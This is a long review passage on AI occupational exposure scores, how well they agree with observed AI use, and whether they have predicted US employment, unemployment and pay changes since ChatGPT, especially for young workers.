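Eloundou and colleagues had reported that their scores were mostly unrelated to an earlier version of the Felten index. Their test was different because it held seven other technology scores constant, so it measured only what the index added to those scores. The seven scores probably already captured most of what the index shares with beta.

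Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, compared six scores. Four came from different language models applying the Eloundou rubric, and each pair of these correlated above 0.88. The Felten index agreed closely with these four. Webb's patent-based AI score was almost unrelated to the other five. It measures what inventors patent, so an occupation can rank high on it and low on the others without either ranking being wrong.

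Ogut and Yin also built an index that contains no information about AI. They took 232 O*NET ratings of skills, abilities and working conditions and extracted the dimension that accounts for the most variation between occupations. It runs from reading and working with computers to strength and manual dexterity. This index has a rank correlation of 0.87 with their combined AI score and 0.91 with the Felten index.

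Much of the agreement between AI exposure scores is about which jobs people do at a desk. That makes the ranking robust, but anything else that affects desk jobs, such as remote work or a slump in the technology industry, could easily look like an effect of AI exposure.

### Choices that change the number of exposed workers

*Who Counts as Exposed?* shows that a high correlation guarantees little. For the paper, seven openly available language models rated O*NET tasks again in 2026, using a new rubric that assumes a more capable system, which can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs. The researchers released two versions of the index, one that uses only these ratings and one that weights the seven models to fit Claude use. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

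| Credit for E2 tasks (δ) | Eloundou and colleagues | New index | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The Eloundou count rises more than thirteenfold as δ goes from 0 to 1, although every task keeps the same rating. The new index also gives this partial credit to tasks that need image or video understanding. It gives a higher count of exposed workers than the old index at δ = 0 and a far lower one at δ = 1. The choice of δ therefore determines whether AI exposure appears to have grown or shrunk since 2023.

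The instructions to the raters matter almost as much. When the researchers ran the seven models without news and research passages, details of working conditions, or the requirement to split each task into steps, the number of exposed workers rose from 39.0 million to 69.0 million, with δ at 0.5.

The Eloundou scores and the fitted index have a rank correlation of 0.91, but some occupations score very differently on the two. Paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86, while general pediatricians fall from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. A researcher comparing hundreds of occupations might hardly notice these differences, but they would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to train as a court reporter.

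The choice of rating model has a similar effect. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which scores a different kind of exposure, compared three models. Each gave a zero to about 43 percent of tasks, but they differed in how much exposure they assigned overall.

### Scores that rise with AI capability

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, scored the same tasks at four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that can carry out multi-step work. They split each task into about five subtasks, 99,157 in total, and had three language models rate each subtask at every stage.

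The ratings give the percentage of a task's time that AI could save (A), the percentage of the task that it could complete without a person (B), and the percentage on which people keep an advantage (C), for instance because someone has to be there. The task's exposure is

E = (A + B + 100 − C) ÷ 3

If AI could save 60 percent of the time on a task and complete 30 percent of it alone, and people kept the advantage on half of it, the task's exposure score would be (60 + 30 + 50) ÷ 3, or about 47.

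Average exposure across occupations rose from 12 before chatbots to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. The three models' scores put occupations in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.9, but implied different rates of progress. OpenAI's model gave the highest average score for the earliest stage and the lowest for agents, and Anthropic's did the reverse.

These scores are better than a fixed score for testing timing, because they can show whether an occupation began to change when its exposure rose. But the models rated all four stages in 2026, so their ratings of what a chatbot could do in 2023 may reflect what people have since written about it. The task lists that a language model produced for 1880 may have a similar problem.

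### Agreement with actual AI use

Records of Claude use seem to support the Eloundou ratings strongly. According to Anthropic, tasks rated E1 account for 68 percent of use, although GPT-4 gave that rating to only about 14 percent of tasks. Tasks rated as having no exposure account for 3 percent.

The ratings do much worse at separating tasks within the exposed group. *Who Counts as Exposed?* measures this by the chance that a task with recorded use scores higher than one without, counting ties as half, so random scores would give 50 percent. For the Eloundou ratings, the chance is 77 percent across all tested tasks but only 54 percent among those with a beta of at least 0.5. The new index reaches 64 percent. The 77 percent figure is partly circular, because Anthropic's measure sets use to zero for every task that Eloundou and colleagues considered unexposed.

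Surveys that ask workers whether they use AI avoid this circularity, but two studies that used the same survey program got very different results. Ogut and Yin compared their combined score with the 2024 survey across 333 occupations and found a rank correlation of 0.28. Dominski and colleagues used four later waves, from August 2025 to May 2026, and kept the 141 occupations with at least 20 respondents. They found a rank correlation of 0.71 for gamma and 0.70 for a 2023 version of the Felten index that covers only language modeling.

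If scores and AI use were both normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.28 would mean that the more exposed occupation had the higher rate of use in about 59 percent of pairs of occupations. With a correlation of 0.71, it would have the higher rate in about 76 percent.

Small samples probably explain much of the difference. If 30 percent of an occupation's workers use AI and the survey reaches only five of them, the estimated rate will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Such errors weaken the correlation even when the score is good. Dominski and colleagues excluded the smallest samples and gave more weight to occupations with more respondents. AI use also had at least another year to spread, and early users in 2024 may have been a less typical group. The higher figures are the better guide to how the scores relate to AI use now, at least in larger occupations.

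This is a real success for the 2023 scores, because Eloundou and colleagues published them more than two years before these surveys. But the scores may not predict AI use much better than Ogut and Yin's index of desk work, which ignores AI but is very similar to them.

Newer ratings are not clearly better than the old ones either. Dominski and colleagues' score for agents correlates at 0.57 with reported use, compared with 0.73 for gamma. The increase in their score from chatbots to reasoning models correlates slightly better, at 0.77, but it is the best of seven versions they compared with the same survey.

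### Faults that matter for prediction

Even if a score correctly reflects where AI is used, it can be a poor measure of how much labor AI saves. Suppose AI cuts the time for every task in one occupation by 40 percent. The Eloundou score counts only tasks whose time falls by at least 50 percent, so this occupation scores zero, although it needs 40 percent less labor for the same output. In another occupation, ChatGPT halves the time for tasks that fill half the week and does nothing for the rest. That occupation could score 0.5, although it needs only 25 percent less labor.

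The theoretical scores also describe old technology. When people rated tasks for Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models, and the rubric counted image tools as added software. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) warns that others often leave out such limits when they reuse the scores. Progress since those ratings has been uneven across occupations. In Dominski and colleagues' ratings, the step from reasoning models to agents added 19 points for a group of miscellaneous office workers but only 2.5 for roofers. A 2023 score may still rank these two groups correctly while greatly understating the gap between them.

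O*NET updates only some occupations each year, which adds a further delay. A score may therefore cover tasks that workers have already handed to software and leave out the checking and correcting that AI has added to their jobs. Old descriptions do have one advantage for a historical test, because chatbots cannot have influenced a task list recorded before they existed.

Most scores also lack good data on how much time each task takes. Eloundou and colleagues admit that this gives "curious results", such as fairly high exposure for barbers, who might keep records and order supplies but spend most of the day cutting hair. Weighting tasks differently rarely changes the overall results. Eloundou and colleagues got similar findings with O*NET's importance ratings, and Dominski and colleagues got nearly identical scores whether they weighted tasks by importance, by frequency or not at all. The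 lack of time data therefore mainly affects forecasts about particular occupations.

BLS points out that all five of its sources treat tasks, abilities or activities as independent. In practice, one slow step can hold up the rest. If a clerk prepares the accounts in half the time but still waits a week for a manager's signature, the firm may not close its books any sooner.

Like earlier exposure scores, ratings of tasks or abilities leave out costs, adoption and demand. Measures of observed use capture some adoption, but only after it has happened.

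## Whether language-model exposure scores have predicted employment

US data to mid-2026 show no clear fall in total employment in the occupations most exposed to language models, compared with other occupations. The number of young people in those occupations has fallen, including when exposure is measured with scores that researchers fixed in early 2023. Economists still disagree about how much of this decline AI caused. Nobody has yet shown that the scores forecast the decline better than a simple alternative would have.

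### How the usual comparison works

Most studies compare occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. The subtraction removes anything that affected all occupations equally, such as population growth. The remaining difference is the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

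The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is a simple example. They sorted occupations into fifths using Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 ratings, then counted full-time workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, its employment would stand at 110 percent of the starting level instead of 89 percent, and

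1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Its employment is therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been. The calculation uses AI exposure only to sort occupations, so the 19 percent would also include the effect of anything else that lowered employment among young office workers after 2022.

Using ChatGPT's release as the starting date is also somewhat arbitrary. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, point out that language models were improving before the release and have improved faster since. The release changed public awareness more than it changed what the technology could do.

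### What else changed around 2022

Exposed occupations mostly involve desk work, which many people could do from home during the pandemic. Dominski and colleagues report that in spring 2020 unemployment rose by about 16 percentage points in the quarter of occupations whose AI exposure later rose least, but by only about 5 points in the quarter whose exposure rose most. In a comparison that starts in 2020 or 2021, the recovery of less exposed occupations will therefore appear as a relative decline in exposed ones.

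Ogut and Yin matched six exposure scores to 8.9 million American Community Survey records from 2015 to 2024 and estimated how the link between exposure and employment changed after 2022. The estimates ranged from −0.197 to −0.262 for the five scores that broadly agree, and the estimate for Webb's patent-based score was close to zero. The combined estimate for the five was −0.239, with a standard error of 0.090, which would normally count as good evidence of a decline.

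When Ogut and Yin left out 2020 and 2021, the estimate rose by 0.28, from negative to +0.042 (standard error 0.114). That change is about four times the difference between the highest and lowest of the five similar scores.

A before-and-after comparison can show a fall in relative employment when it has only returned to its earlier level after a temporary rise. Suppose employment in exposed occupations, relative to others, was 100 from 2015 to 2019, rose to 107 in 2020 and 2021, then returned to 100. The average for the first seven years is 102, so the comparison would show a fall of 2 points.

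Ogut and Yin's result is a strong reason to distrust estimates that use the pandemic years as a baseline. But their data combine workers of all ages and stop in 2024, so the result does not rule out a later decline or one limited to young people.

Interest rates are another possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk that a worker in each of 22 broad occupation groups would be claiming benefits. In the most exposed groups, this risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after the release.

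In Frank and colleagues' initial regression, exposed occupations appeared to have done much worse since the release. Once the regression allowed exposed and unexposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the extra effect after the release was no longer significant and added less than 0.001 to R². The records cover less than eleven years, with only a few large swings in interest rates, so the regression cannot cleanly separate the effect of interest rates from that of other changes in the same years. The early rise in claims is harder to dismiss, since chatbots could not have caused it before they were in use.

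Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested interest rates differently and found almost no role for them. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation had responded to past rate changes moved their estimate for young workers from −17.9 to −17.8 percentage points. But they based the adjustment on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so the adjustment may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

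Small samples add a different kind of error. The Current Population Survey, which is used to calculate the official unemployment rate, covers about 60,000 households each month. If it finds 50 young workers in an occupation in each of two periods, the estimated growth will typically be off by about 20 percent by chance. These errors partly cancel across hundreds of occupations, but the estimate for any single occupation is unreliable.

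### Total employment

In the ADP sample, total employment grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. If the 2023 scores are read as a forecast that exposed occupations would shrink, that forecast has been wrong so far for this group as a whole.

Dominski and colleagues reach a similar result with the Current Population Survey. They compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026 and measured how much each occupation's exposure had risen as AI advanced. Each additional standard deviation of increase in exposure was associated with 1.9 percent lower employment, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about 5 percent to a gain of about 1 percent. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between the average office support occupation and the average computer occupation.

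These data fit a modest loss of employment as well as they fit no loss. Workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment, so an 8 percent decline among them would by itself lower the total by about 2 percent.

Fortune (2026) reports that in July Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 18 months of the company's research and saw no significant impact of AI on the US labor market. A month earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Amodei was talking about the future, so McCrory's assessment of the present does not contradict him.

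### Young workers

The best national evidence of a decline also comes from Dominski and colleagues, who adjusted for the age, education, sex, race and region of each occupation's workers. The table gives the percentage change in the number of workers, in log points, for each additional standard deviation of growth in AI exposure, with 95 percent margins of error. The earlier period covers three-year changes that ended before ChatGPT's release.

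| Workers | Early 2023 to early 2026 | Earlier period |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.9 (±2.8) | +0.5 (±2.5) |
| Under 30 | −8.2 (±3.8) | −0.7 (±4.0) |
| Under 30, no bachelor's degree | −9.8 (±5.1) | −1.3 (±4.4) |
| Under 30, bachelor's degree | −2.9 (±6.8) | −1.4 (±6.1) |

The decline was clearest among young people without a degree, who get less attention than graduates in the debate about AI. Office and administrative jobs accounted for 42 percent of the estimated decline among workers under 30. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, customer service representatives accounted for 35 percent of the loss of young workers.

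Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for only 2 percent of the decline, although their exposure had risen the most. A forecaster who used the scores to predict which occupations would suffer would have ranked computer programmers near the top and missed the occupations where most of the decline occurred.

About two-fifths of the estimate comes from occupations with below-average increases in exposure, such as nursing, where the number of young workers held up or grew. Strong demand for health care, even if unrelated to AI, would therefore make AI look more harmful to office jobs. Comparing occupations only within the same broad group removes this problem. The estimate for workers under 30 is then −9.7, slightly more negative than before, which makes a general slump in office work a less likely explanation.

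The timing is less convincing because the main result depends on the first two quarters of 2026. The estimate was −3.2 for the three years to the end of 2025 and −8.2 for the three years to the first quarter of 2026. With standard errors of about 2.7 on each estimate, that 5-point change could easily be chance.

The ADP records show a decline that started earlier. The figures from different versions of this research do not form a single series because they were not all calculated the same way. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative fall of 16 percent for workers aged 22 to 25, after adjusting for changes at each firm. The 19 percent figure in the August 2026 version is not adjusted for those changes. The unadjusted gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 points in about a year.

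Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that improvements to their data processing left the simple patterns much the same but made the firm-adjusted estimates more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

Even in the payroll data, the scores only roughly predict employment in individual occupations. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in about 60 percent of occupations in the least exposed fifth and about 30 percent in the most exposed fifth. If the two groups contain equal numbers of occupations, predicting growth for all of the first and decline for all of the second would have been right about 65 percent of the time. Prediction would be harder for occupations in the middle three-fifths.

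### Why results for young workers differ

In regressions on the ADP records, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. This adjustment is appropriate if graduate jobs suffered because the pandemic damaged students' education, but it removes part of AI's real effect if they suffered because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

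The results also depend on which firms are sampled. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their figures for 2022–2024 with the American Community Survey. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 points at ADP firms but 2 points in the national survey, where the confidence interval included zero.

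The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ for education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers did 7 points worse in the ADP data and 25 points better in the survey. The Census Bureau changed its population weights for 2024, which explains some of the difference. Applying the 19 percent figure to young workers across the country would still be a mistake.

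Remote work is perhaps the hardest explanation to separate from AI. It may make inexperienced staff more expensive to train, and the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with. Dominski and colleagues' estimate moved only from −8.2 to −7.6 when they allowed for growth in remote work. When they also allowed for how common remote work was at the start, it shrank to −4.7 and was only marginally significant. Dominski and colleagues note that Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using different data, found that the link with AI fell to about zero after accounting for remote work.

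Remote work and interest rates do not obviously explain one result from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people have Claude do tasks for them from those where Claude mainly assists them. In occupations where having Claude do tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percent lower, and this link weakened steadily with age. Assistive use had no clear link with young workers' employment. This supports an AI explanation, though people may hand more tasks to Claude in jobs that were already easy to cut.

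Both studies suggest that employers hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. At ADP firms, the rate at which young workers left their jobs has fallen since 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. A general hiring slowdown could also produce this pattern, because people who have just left school or college depend on new openings. It might hurt exposed occupations more, since many require a degree and their workers start later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree.

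For college graduates, the evidence is mixed. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) sorts people by college major and finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates of the most AI-exposed majors. Sorting by major has an advantage over sorting by occupation because it can include people who never found work in their field.

Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study graduates. Those who finished college from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the gap opened before ChatGPT was released. This timing is consistent with a later effect of AI, but it suggests that some of the gap had another cause.

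Dominski and colleagues also cite research from Nordic countries that found little effect on young workers. If AI's abilities alone determined hiring, similar jobs should show similar declines in different countries. The contrast with the US suggests that local conditions also affect hiring, or that something specific to the US explains part of the American result.

### Unemployment

Unemployment rates have mostly not risen faster in exposed occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) tested five exposure scores in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization. By their main score, the Felten index, unemployment rose 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were also no more likely than before to leave the labor force or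 move to less exposed occupations.

On two of the five scores, unemployment rose more in the most exposed group than among everyone else. The difference was about 0.2 points with Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 ratings and about 0.3 points with the score by Eisfeldt and colleagues. These two scores are closely related, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

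In a March 2026 study using its measure of observed exposure, Anthropic also found no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers. It did find signs that hiring of young people had slowed. According to TechInformed, their job-finding rate in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The decline was barely statistically significant, and some of these people may have stayed in their old jobs or returned to school.

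Unemployment statistics can easily miss a hiring slowdown. The Current Population Survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a 22-year-old who wanted to become a bookkeeper but has only worked in a café counts as an unemployed café worker while she is looking for work. If she stops looking and goes back to college, she does not count as unemployed.

In more recent data on graduates of all ages, Dominski and colleagues found that between early 2023 and early 2026, each additional standard deviation of growth in exposure was associated with a 0.55 percentage point rise in graduates' unemployment rate. But the number of employed graduates aged 30 to 49 in the same occupations also grew. Exposed occupations may have been gaining and losing graduates at the same time, which neither the employment count nor the unemployment rate would show alone.

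### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Their records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in some highly exposed, well-paid jobs, so total pay could have changed in ways they did not observe.

Dominski and colleagues found that real hourly earnings grew about 2 percent more for each standard deviation of growth in exposure. But the difference disappeared when they used a different method to compare workers with similar characteristics. Average earnings had probably risen because fewer young, lower-paid people worked in the occupations where exposure grew more.

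Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users in Denmark, and Dominski and colleagues count their work among the studies that found little overall effect on jobs or earnings. According to Frank and colleagues, a second round of Danish data shows that nearly everyone in workplaces that support chatbots uses them, with no measurable effect on earnings. Users' wages already differed from non-users' before ChatGPT, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading.

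*Graduating into Disruption* gives a much larger figure for new American graduates. Earnings fell by 13 percent among those from the most exposed majors, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. A study that compared pay within each occupation would miss that part of the loss.

More encouragingly, Frank and colleagues report that graduates whose courses had covered more of what language models can do found work faster after ChatGPT's release, and earned more if they entered highly exposed occupations. However, the data company Revelio Labs estimated these salaries with a statistical model, and the study excludes anyone who had no job within three years. The Census Bureau findings are more worrying for graduates as a group because they include a loss of employment.

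### Combining several scores to predict unemployment

Most of this research uses exposure scores to look for effects of AI, but Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested the scores as predictors. Their main outcome was the chance that a worker from a given occupation was receiving unemployment benefits in a given state and month between 2010 and 2020. They also tested how well the scores predicted people leaving their jobs and changes in the skills each occupation needs.

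The study used a dozen measures, including Frey and Osborne's probabilities, an early version of the Felten index, Webb's patent scores, and older measures of computer use and routine work. The table shows how much of the variation in unemployment risk different predictors explained. The figures come from the 2023 preprint, and *PNAS Nexus* published a later version in 2025.

| Predictors | Variation explained |
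|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 0.1% |
| Computer use | 1.3% |
| Arntz and colleagues' score, the best single one | 10.7% |
| All the scores together | 29.1% |
| Skills, education, state, year and month | 57.9% |
| Skills, education, state, year, month and all the scores | 76.2% |

Individual exposure scores predicted unemployment poorly, but using them all together explained 18 percentage points more of its variation than skills, education, place and time explained alone. Frank, Ahn and Moro conclude that the scores capture different aspects of exposure, and they take the improvement as a sign that technology substantially affects unemployment.

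The combined model, however, has negative weights for Frey and Osborne's probabilities and for a score of suitability for machine learning. Other things equal, it therefore predicts less unemployment in occupations that are more exposed by these measures. One of its largest positive weights is for exposure to robots. The model may describe very well which occupations have high unemployment without showing that AI exposure causes it.

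The records sort workers into about 22 broad occupation groups. A regression with a dozen scores has a lot of flexibility to match each group's average unemployment, whatever the scores measure. Frank, Ahn and Moro used cross-validation to check the model on data they had held back, and the improvement remained. But cross-validation usually splits observations at random, so the model could have been fitted to data on construction workers in Ohio from one month and tested on the same group in the next. Holding back whole occupation groups or later years would have been a harder test.

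Another weakness is that the outcomes begin in 2010, but Frey and Osborne published their probabilities in 2013 and Webb's scores appeared in 2019. Most of the unemployment that Webb's scores helped to explain had already happened by then. The model also leaves out each occupation's previous unemployment rate, the obvious simple predictor to compare the scores with, because some occupations, such as construction work, have high unemployment every year.

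The data end two years before ChatGPT, and none of the scores came from ratings of language models. The research supports using several scores together, but it cannot show that any of them predicts how language models will affect employment.

### Agreement with official projections

Anthropic also compared its observed exposure scores with BLS employment projections for 2024 to 2034. According to The Decoder, projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, and the correlation is weak. At that rate, computer programmers, who score about 75 percent, would have 4.5 points less growth over the decade than an occupation that scores zero.

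Anthropic's comparison shows that its measure agrees slightly with BLS projections, which may be wrong themselves. Those projections have been only slightly more accurate than extending past trends. The agreement could also come from shared information. Programming jobs were already declining, which could have lowered the BLS projection, and programmers were early users of AI, which raised their observed exposure.

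### Which scores came before the outcomes

The table compares the dates when researchers fixed several scores with the periods those scores have helped to explain.

| Score | Fixed in | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb's AI patent score | 2020 | Employment to 2024 | No clear link |
| Felten index | 2021 | Unemployment, 2022 to early 2025 | No relative rise |
| GPT-4 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues | March 2023 | Workers under 30, early 2023 to early 2026 | −10.3 log points |
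| Felten index, language-model version | 2023 | Workers under 30, early 2023 to early 2026 | −9.2 log points |
| Share of Claude use that automates tasks | March 2025 | Workers aged 22–25, late 2022 to mid-2026 | About −10% |
| Dominski and colleagues' score | 2026 | Workers under 30, early 2023 to early 2026 | −8.2 log points |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | March 2026 | Unemployment since late 2022 | No systematic rise |

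The last three scores use information from during or after the period they are used to explain. Dominski and colleagues' own ratings date from 2026, so they repeated their main test with the two scores from 2023. The declines per standard deviation were slightly larger than with their own score, so hindsight in the ratings is unlikely to explain the declines.

Researchers chose which outcome to test after looking at the data. The 2023 scores rate occupations, so they give no reason to expect losses among people under 30 but not among their older colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues drew attention to young workers in August 2025. The decline since then is better evidence because they had already named the group and the direction. In their data the gap has kept widening, and Dominski and colleagues find their largest declines in 2026.

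It is less clear that the scores beat the trend benchmark. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between mid-2020 and November 2022. Extending that decline at the same rate to June 2026 would have predicted a further fall of about 19 points, and the actual fall was about 17 or 18. A forecaster could therefore have come within about two points by extending the earlier trend, without knowing about language models.

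A forecaster who measured the trend from 2018 would have predicted almost no change, because the fall after mid-2020 had only reversed a rise early in the pandemic. The national survey data also support the scores, because exposed occupations had not been losing young workers in the three-year periods before ChatGPT. To settle the question, researchers would have to choose the trend period in advance and report forecast errors with and without the exposure score, which none of these studies does.

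## Where the historical pattern may fail for AI that does most cognitive work

In the twentieth century, occupations that were more exposed to new technology usually grew more slowly but seldom disappeared. Four conditions helped produce this pattern. Machines left some of each occupation's tasks to people, firms took decades to adopt them, new kinds of work needed people, and people who lost their jobs could find work in other occupations. A single AI technology able to do most cognitive tasks in most occupations could weaken all four conditions at once. None had clearly failed by late 2026, though slow adoption looks the most likely to fail.

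### When few tasks are left for people

Historically, an occupation kept more of its workers when its exposure was concentrated in some of its tasks. This protection weakens once a technology reaches most of them. Suppose all tasks count equally, a share p of them has an exposure of 1, and the rest have an exposure of 0. Then

mean exposure = p

exposure concentration = p − p² = p(1 − p)

If the exposed tasks score h instead of 1, concentration is h²p(1 − p), which rises and falls in the same way.

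The last column of the table assumes that every task used to take equal time and that machines now do the exposed ones without labor. Each worker can then produce 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as much as before, so sales must grow by the same multiple to keep everyone employed.

| Share of tasks exposed | Concentration | Sales needed to keep every worker |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.19 | 1.3 times as much |
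| Half | 0.25 | 2 times as much |
| Nine-tenths | 0.09 | 10 times as much |
| All | 0 | No amount is enough |

Until half of an occupation's tasks are exposed, each additional exposed task raises both mean exposure and concentration, and their historical effects on employment partly cancel. After that, concentration falls while mean exposure keeps rising, so both changes point towards job losses, and no offset remains when the direct loss from mean exposure is greatest.

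The historical estimates are a poor guide to the bottom rows of the table. Schmidt and colleagues counted only about 5 percent of patent-task pairs as matches, so even a very high score on their scale does not mean that machines could do nearly the whole job. Mean exposure and concentration also rose together in their data, with a correlation of about 0.8, but among occupations that AI could mostly do, concentration would fall as mean exposure rose.

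Weaving is the best evidence that an occupation can grow even when people do only a small share of the original work. Machines took over 98 percent of the labor in a yard of cloth, which would put concentration at only about 0.02, yet the number of weavers rose because sales grew more than fiftyfold. No amount of growth in local telephone calls could have saved operators' jobs, because automatic exchanges connected calls without them. Automating the last 2 percent of an occupation's tasks can therefore affect employment more than automating the first 98 percent.

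Employers also have a special reason to automate the last human task. William Kerr, commenting on the work of Schmidt and colleagues, cites an argument by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb about "closing the loop". Automating the last human step in a warehouse saves a wage and also lets the firm change the building's location and layout. Kerr visited a heavily automated warehouse where goods no longer had to be grouped by type or owner, and most sat on deep shelves that people could not easily reach.

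### Reasons some tasks may stay with people

Customers may insist on a person, or the law may require one. Kerr gives the example of a school bus that drives itself. Most parents would still want an adult on board to look after the children, so the driver's job might continue without the driving, perhaps as something closer to teaching.

A rule requiring a person's involvement protects an occupation better than it protects the number of jobs in it. Kerr also describes IONIC Health, a Brazilian company whose technology lets people operate medical scanners remotely. One operator can now run several machines at different sites by working during time once spent waiting. Similarly, if the law required an accountant to sign every set of accounts that AI prepared, the occupation would survive, but one accountant might sign for a hundred firms.

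Another argument is that automation can make the remaining work more valuable. In Autor and Thompson's data, the number of proofreaders fell by 60 percent between 1980 and 2018, while their hourly pay rose by 44 percent, compared with 20 percent in other occupations. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew about two and a half times between 2000 and 2018, but their pay rose more slowly than other people's. Both patterns fit the idea that software took over easy tasks from proofreaders and a hard one, knowing the streets, from drivers.

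Autor and Thompson's economic model predicts that experts' pay rises as machines take over more of the tasks that require less expertise. When machines reach the experts' own level, pay drops and less expert workers enter the occupation. The model assumes that every occupation contains some basic tasks that machines cannot do, and that customers buy a lot more when prices fall. It is useful for studying partial automation, but its assumptions exclude the case in which AI can do everything.

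If this first condition failed, occupations in which AI does only some of the tasks would begin to shrink as fast as those in which it does all of them. Surveys of how people spend their working time could show the change earlier, because workers who hand tasks to AI would no longer spend the saved hours on their other tasks, and employers would cut those hours instead.

### A projection for the next decade

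Schmidt and colleagues used their model to project how AI will shift employment between occupations over ten years. They assumed that AI can do cognitive tasks but not manual or interpersonal ones. They counted a cognitive task as fully exposed if it takes less than a year to learn, half exposed if it takes one to five years, and not exposed if it takes longer. A language model estimated the training time for each task.

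The projection also assumes that the cost of AI falls by 14 percent a year, the average rate for computer hardware between 1984 and 2015. At that rate, AI would cost about 78 percent less after ten years. The projection uses the historical effects of mean exposure and concentration to determine how readily firms would replace workers with AI, so it treats AI as similar to earlier machines in this respect.

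The table gives the projected yearly change in demand for the first group relative to the second, in percent. The last column uses Eloundou and colleagues' ratings in place of the researchers' assumption about which tasks AI can do.

| Groups compared | Main projection | With Eloundou ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least educated fifths | −0.65 | −1.21 |
| Managers and middle-wage | −0.59 | −1.05 |
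| Sales or professional and middle-wage | −0.29 | −0.82 |
| Clerical or technical and middle-wage | −0.85 | −1.12 |
| Most and least female fifths | −0.53 | −0.56 |

Over a decade, demand for the most educated occupations would fall by about 6 percent relative to the least educated, or 11 percent with the Eloundou ratings. This would reverse the historical pattern. The same researchers attribute to technology a gain of 1.1 percentage points a year for the most educated fifth from 1910 to 2020, so the fall in the main projection is a little over half as large as the past gain per decade. Occupations with average education requirements would do worst.

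The result for women surprised the economist Michèle Tertilt, because teaching, nursing and childcare seem hard to automate. Dimitris Papanikolaou, one of the researchers, attributed it to the large number of women in clerical and administrative jobs. Most of those jobs are exposed under either set of ratings, which may be why the estimate barely changes between the two columns.

About a third of all tasks are exposed in the main projection. If exposure were all or nothing, concentration at that level would be about 0.22, close to its maximum of 0.25. The projection therefore describes AI at a stage where the unexposed tasks still protect workers nearly as much as they ever can. It also covers only relative demand and leaves out new tasks that AI creates.

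### What AI could do by late 2026

Exempting tasks that take more than five years to learn already looks wrong for some kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. Few people could do such work with less than five years of training.

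The exemption covers only about 5 percent of tasks, so removing it would probably not change the projection much. Treating tasks that take one to five years as half exposed matters more, because they make up 32 percent of the total.

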